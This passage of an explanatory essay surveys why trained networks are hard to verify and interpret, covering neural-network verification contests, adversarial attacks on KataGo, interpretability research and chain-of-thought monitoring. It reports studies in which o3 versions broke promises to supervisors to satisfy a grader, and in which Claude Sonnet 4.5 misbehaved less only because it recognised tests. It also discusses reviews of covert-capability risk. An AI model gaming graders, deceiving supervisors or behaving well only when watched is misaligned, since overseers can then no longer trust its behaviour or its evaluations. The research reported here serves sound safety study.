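Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the quick calculation shows only that y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because no single x gives the first unit its highest value and the second its lowest. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0, where the second unit switches on. Below 0, that unit is off and y = x + 1, which is less than 1. From 0 upwards, both units are on and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. This proves that y never exceeds 1, so it stays below the required 1.5.

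Each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so verifiers depend on limits tight enough to rule out huge groups of cases at once. Networks of this size advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and they are a standard test in an annual verification contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed about two minutes per problem. Its winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 by finding an input that broke the rule being checked.

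*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million weights. This is an upper limit on the size of network that entrants could certify there, since a verifier can run out of time. Some of the problems for this classifier allowed only one pixel to change. The contest's two transformers for classifying photographs have just 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and they label only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 2,700 times as many weights as the image classifier and about five million times as many as the transformers.

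Verifiers also need a precise statement to prove, and nobody can write one for "this photograph shows a dog". Many of the contest's problems instead test whether tiny changes to an input can change the answer. For the transformers that classify photographs, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255 of its range, so a proof doesn't cover the same dog from another angle. One set of problems concerns chatbot safety, but the proofs cover only a small classifier that reads a 30-number summary of each sentence, not the language model that produces the summary.

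Proofs about hand-written programs also take a lot of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The work took roughly 20 person-years. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes an annual contest for programs that verify code, but most software has never had a full proof. People who use a trained network instead of a written program therefore give up an option that programmers seldom used. This matters most in fields such as aviation, where regulators want high assurance.

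Verifiers can also have bugs. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is largely the work of Anthropic's Claude Code, which two researchers used to build it in two months. When a tool reports an input that breaks the rule, the organizers can check it by running the network on that input. A claim that no such input exists is much harder to check, so a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

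### Proofs about the system around the network

Some researchers want to avoid this problem by writing proofs about an explicit model of the world instead of the network's weights. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier proves that the specification holds in the world model or limits the probability that the system will violate it.

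Suppose a network controls the gate of a reservoir, and the water must never rise above 100 meters. According to the world model, inflow raises the level by at most 3 meters an hour. A short rule makes the gate release at least 3 meters' worth of water an hour whenever the level is 97 or more, and the network decides everything else. If the level is below 97 at the start of an hour, it can't be above 100 at the end, and if it starts between 97 and 100, it can't rise. This guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to inspect its weights.

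A safety proof for a reservoir no longer applies if a storm raises the water level by 5 meters an hour and the proof assumed a slower rise. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine can't make a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone would need a model of what every DNA sequence does in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that a world model needs to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and that it can deliberately overestimate the danger. This works for a reservoir, where engineers can assume a worse storm than any on record. It is much less convincing for an assistant that talks to people all day, because nobody has a model of human behavior that could support such a proof, or an agreed formula for harm. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't solve either problem.

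### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. This program could make only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict how KataGo would respond.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

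A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker is generally so weak at Go that it loses to amateurs. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until about one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

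KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games, but after more training it won 47% against the same version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions and two other defenses:

| Defense | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
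|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 96% |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution leads the network to judge whether stones are safe by a local calculation that fails on large rings. A network that used a transformer instead also lost to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against itself. A novice can learn to avoid the trap in a few minutes, but nobody knew which weights to change to make KataGo avoid it. The passing mistake was easier to fix because people could state the remedy as a rule.

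The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

Such weaknesses also have causes other than opacity. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a different attack, in which an adversary removes some of a player's options in small games such as simplified poker. As the poker variant grew from 50 to 5,531 states, the attack went from 2.2 to 4.8 times as effective as removing options at random. Some of the players the attack beat store their strategy in a plain table that a person could read.

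### What has a model learned to want?

A model's reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its work. The reward shows that the model did something that scored well, but not why the model did it. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that has learned to do what its developers intend acts identically to one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

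Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

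The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 sets of coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's style preferences more often, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. None of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

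In some transcripts, models recognized a stated preference as a test and sided with the user because they expected a grader to reward that. This gave the researchers a good reason to use documents instead of telling the model about the grader in its prompt.

The experiment is also the best evidence that people can find out what such models have learned, because it exposed a hidden tendency without anyone reading the weights. But the researchers had to suspect the tendency first, whereas a chess programmer can see what a hand-written evaluation rewards by reading the code.

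Developers face the same uncertainty when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the ability to do serious harm without being caught. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most important claim in the argument.

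METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing.

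Earlier reviews relied on similar evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based some of its reassurance on the models' limited ability. In March 2026, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

An argument from limited ability doesn't require anyone to know what a model is aiming for. However, it gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic itself warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Employers rely on supervision and a good record to trust people whose brains they can't read. Developers can do the same with models, but a good record is weaker evidence if a model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested, which Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument.

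### Is machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance talk, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine, but they had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos but not for health care.

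One of his examples was batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Nearly everyone used it, and the usual explanation was that it kept the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. The following year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made those distributions less steady, and the networks still trained quickly. The explanation researchers had relied on for three years was therefore probably wrong, and Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

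Rahimi and Recht also described an engineer whose network's error rate rose from under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how some software rounded numbers. Without an explanation of why training works, an engineer can't predict which small changes matter.

Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was missing, even though the networks worked.

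History supports LeCun about the order of events. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. But the theory then told engineers something that tinkering had not. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

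1 − T₂/T₁

A heat engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin can turn at most one third of its heat into work, however good the engineering. Scaling laws give AI developers similar forecasts, but they come from fitting curves and don't explain the curves' shape. Some optimizers lost part of their advantage in fair tests, which is another sign that the field sometimes mistakes weak comparisons for knowledge. But careful experiments exposed that mistake without any deep theory. Rahimi and Recht had asked for theorems and for more of these simple experiments.

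Statisticians had a version of this argument before deep learning. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Leo Breiman described two groups. One assumes a formula for how nature produces the data, estimates the formula's parameters and draws conclusions from them. The other treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a method by how well it predicts new data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group and thought they were missing important problems.

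His strongest point was that a readable model can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a researcher wants to predict an illness from the best five of 30 measurements. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and many may predict almost equally well while suggesting different causes. Anyone can read the chosen formula, but the causes it suggests may be an accident of the data.

The statistician David Cox answered that people often need predictions for conditions the data don't cover, and that such predictions require some understanding of the process. More recent evidence supports both sides. The transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law, so the forces it predicted were wrong. In one comparison of single weather forecasts, learned models did worse than a physics-based model on record heat, but in later tests learned ensembles beat a physics-based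 ensemble on heat beyond the historical record.

### Fewer ideas, fewer places to test them

If nobody can explain why a method works, researchers may have to pay for a larger experiment to find out whether it works at a larger scale. This favors methods that run well on existing machines, and people who have access to those machines.

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker used the term "the hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors ran them slowly. They started to succeed when researchers adopted graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker recounts that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.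 She worries that today's specialized chips will make it even harder for ideas that need other kinds of calculation to succeed.

The transformer may have succeeded because it suits the available hardware. It processes all positions in a text at once, which graphics chips do well, while an LSTM has to go through them in order. But chip speed can't directly explain the growing advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, because they counted operations instead of time. Hardware may still have contributed indirectly, by giving researchers a reason to spend years improving transformers instead of LSTMs.

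Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in the preceding years, and that companies' research was narrower than universities' but more influential. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined the use of AI in the natural sciences. It found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that the range of topics they cover together is almost 5% smaller. A likely cause is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data.

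Access to compute has become very unequal. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. University researchers can still study small models, but they can draw wrong conclusions from small tests about which methods work at scale.

The weakest complaint about opacity is that it makes research expensive and narrows the field. Large experiments would be expensive even if researchers understood every weight, as they are in particle physics despite its well-developed theory. A field can also narrow because one approach works better, and measurements of the narrowing can't distinguish this from fashion or a lucky match with hardware. Still, a theory that predicted large-scale results from small experiments would help poorer laboratories most.

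### Were hand-designed systems ever understood?

People often don't understand the systems they write, either. Between 1999 and 2015, courts in Britain convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many of them because of false shortfalls reported by Horizon, an accounting system written entirely by programmers. Its faults stayed hidden for so long partly because the people who relied on its figures couldn't check them, and partly because the Post Office kept insisting it was reliable.

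Expert systems, the most ambitious hand-designed AI of the 1980s, had problems too. Their rules typically had the form "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease". Douglas Lenat, who spent decades trying to give computers common sense, liked to tell of a skin disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. Anyone could read the program's rules, but they didn't include the fact that cars don't get measles. If Sutton is right that minds are too complex to write down, we should expect gaps like this.

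Large collections of rules also became hard to maintain. XCON chose the parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company a lot of money. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed every year. An engineer could understand any single rule in a minute, but predicting how a new rule would interact with thousands of others was much harder.

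Written code has the advantage that people can usually repair it once they find the fault, whereas KataGo's developers had no line of code they could change to fix theirs. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years in software that protected much of the web's traffic. The program did not check whether a message was as long as it was stated to be, so an attacker could ask for more data than the message contained and receive passwords from the server's memory. Programmers added a check on the length, which stopped that attack on every server with the new version.

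## How much understanding can be recovered after training?

To repair a trained network as programmers repaired Heartbleed, researchers would first have to work out what its weights do.

Researchers studying a trained network might try to predict how it will behave on new inputs, explain how it carries out one computation, or replace the whole network with an equivalent program that people can read. Prediction doesn't require the other two. A scaling law, for example, forecasts a model's loss without explaining anything the model does. Replacement is the hardest, because the program has to match the network on every input. AI systems turned a Breakout network back into a Python program, but a language model had written that network's weights. Researchers have come close to replacing small networks trained on modular addition. They can explain some individual computations in language models,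 but nobody has come close to replacing a whole language model.

### How researchers look inside

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a certain piece of information. For example, to test whether a language model represents that a sentence is about sport, a researcher runs the model on several hundred sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to identify the sport sentences from them. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. One of the planet-predicting transformers encoded both the shape of the ellipse and the force, though this doesn't establish which one it relied on.

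To test that, researchers change activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes. They can replace an activation with its average value or with its value from another input, as they did when they moved activations from a question about months into an addition problem. They can also steer a model by subtracting its activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, then adding the difference, called a steering vector, in later runs. Such tests can still mislead, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing part and make it look unimportant.

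Researchers using a probe must decide which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a network's concepts without that decision. Researchers developed them because a network may store more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. Suppose three concepts share two units and point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When only the first concept is present, the units hold (1, 0). Multiplying these two values by the matching numbers in each direction and adding the products gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, leaving only the first concept. When the first two concepts are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU leaves both concepts at half strength.

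A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. It expands the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Training reduces a loss such as

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

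To explain a computation, researchers also have to trace how features affect each other. If an earlier feature has a value of 2 and connects to a later one with a weight of 3, it contributes 6. A feature with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.1 contributes only 0.5, so they can usually ignore it. Keeping the large contributions at every layer leaves a circuit that runs from the prompt to the answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the best circuits of this kind don't fully explain how attention heads choose which earlier text to use, and that they are clean only when researchers trace one prompt at a time.

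### How much do the explanations cover?

One way to measure coverage is to substitute the explanation for the part of the network it explains and see how much performance drops. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers obscured this by reporting the change in loss, which looks small. With the Chinchilla constants, for example, cutting compute tenfold raises the loss from 2.32 to 2.58, or 11%. An explanation that raises the loss by that much may therefore have missed what 90% of the training compute achieved.

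Another way is to score descriptions of individual parts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write roughly 100 short Python functions for each weight they sampled. Each function was a guess about where in a text that weight matters, such as just after an opening quotation mark.

Suppose the network's loss is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. Restoring the weight only where the function applies lowers the loss to 2.01, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.08, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. The function may apply to at most half of the text, because otherwise a function that applied everywhere would get a perfect score.

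They tested two ordinary, or dense, networks and two sparse ones, in which training had forced most weights to zero. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Network | On the text used to write the function | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
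| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense networks, nearly all of the apparent success disappeared under the strictest test, partly because many weights have effects too small to measure reliably. In the sparse networks, roughly a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. But passing only means that someone can say when a weight matters, which is much less than knowing what it does.

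A method can also seem to explain a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A coverage figure therefore means little until researchers have compared it with the figure for a suitable random network.

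### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't think of any explanation for it.

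In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that responds to one topic with positive values and to an unrelated topic with negative values counts as two clean poles, although the older view would count it as mixed.

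Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures developed in a sensible way. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In InceptionV1, the architecture seems to have been the main cause of the mixtures. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer made sense to researchers. When Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of them did.

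Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgment. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of topics it responds to depends on how weak a response the auditor counts and how broadly the auditor defines a topic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) measured what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the Anthropic study's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

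Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons add. This technique uses averaged gradients to identify which words an internal signal makes a model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients can spoil these averages and that an improved lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The 1% figure could therefore change as the tool improves.

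Cammarata's colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict the neurons' behavior in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a second AI system used them to predict which passages would make a neuron fire. It was 95% accurate when the other passages were random text. This test is easy, because a random passage is unlikely to be about anything like the *Titanic*. In a harder test, the system simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description. The simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible repair of this kind would.

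Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts and raise the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has far more neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many. Explaining a single prediction therefore means accounting for more parts in a bigger model, even if each part is clear.

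The older and newer observations can both be right, since a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still have one effect. The recent studies make a good case that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed. But someone could know what every neuron does and still not know the algorithm. For example, researchers had described many of Llama's arithmetic neurons as separate rules of thumb before others found that groups of such neurons calculate remainders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have begun to close this gap by tracing circuits directly through neurons, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

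### Training a network to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed how models were trained instead of trying to understand them only afterward. After every optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

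For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's, which determines the closing mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average values, and performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

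In a second circuit, the model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far. In a list of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In 100 tokens, two give only 0.02, which is less than the average for a short, simple list. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible label for the circuit would be.

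Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If developers' training compute grows fivefold a year, an increase that large takes about three to four years. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match leading ones, and they have struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

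Another possibility, which takes less compute, is to use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to mirror a small dense model layer by layer, with learned translations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. The result is preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

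### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders had persistent errors, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that use tools and reason at length.

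The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, which revealed little about whether they were useful. The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

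Now the team starts from a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior in some existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. The researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could make the tests more informative without understanding how the model recognized them.

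One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its expected benefits, and that asking for results within about ten years steers people away from important science. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. DeepMind's team says that an additional researcher will probably achieve more by working on practical problems, but it doesn't say that ambitious work should stop.

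The neuron studies of 2026 partly support the commenter's objection, because they came from people who kept asking basic questions. Their results on practical tasks are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

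### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

A chain of thought is the easiest evidence to read, because the model writes it in ordinary language. Hard problems can force a model to write out its steps, because its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do without writing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although they expect to miss some misbehavior. Researchers have already used it to learn, for example, why some versions of o3 sided with the user.

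A model's chain of thought may be incomplete, or the answer may not depend on it. Qwen3.5-397B solved most four-digit multiplications without writing any steps, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, when explaining how it had added two numbers, described a method it hadn't used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found internal reasoning that never appeared in a model's output. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. Chains of thought are becoming less informative, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

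### What can theory predict before training?

A theory of training could predict some things about a network before it exists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because, like much of physics, it mostly describes overall quantities instead of following every part. They admit that it still plays little role in everyday practice.

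One success concerns the step size η. In a network with one weight, the step is too large if the curvature of the loss is greater than 2/η, which is 100 for a step size of 0.02. The weight then swings back and forth by growing amounts. Real networks have many weights, but when researchers train them on all the data at every step, their largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers have shown theoretically that it stops rising because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

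Theory also provides rules for adjusting the step size when the batch size changes. With plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the step size and taking half as many steps should give nearly the same training run. With optimizers such as Adam, the step size should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a step size twice as large.

The most useful prediction is how settings should change between small models and large ones. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and Adam changes every weight by 0.001 in the same direction. The unit's output changes by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step would change it by 10, so the step size has to be ten times smaller to have the same effect. A set of rules called the maximal update parameterization, or µP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. Developers can tune a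 small model and use µP to convert its settings for a large one, instead of searching for settings again at full size.

The theory behind µP shows only that the best settings stop depending on width as a network becomes infinitely wide. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't predict how quickly this happens. In practice the settings converge fast enough for µP to save a lot of tuning, but researchers still poorly understand why.

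Theory can't yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents from the data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure them, as Gundlach and colleagues did for transformers and LSTMs.

Theory is even less useful for predicting which algorithm a large network will learn. In simplified networks without functions such as ReLU, researchers can calculate the order in which the network learns patterns, starting with the strongest. Llama's developers had no comparable way to predict that their model would add numbers on circles. Simon and colleagues leave most such details to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will be the biology of deep learning while their own theory becomes its physics.
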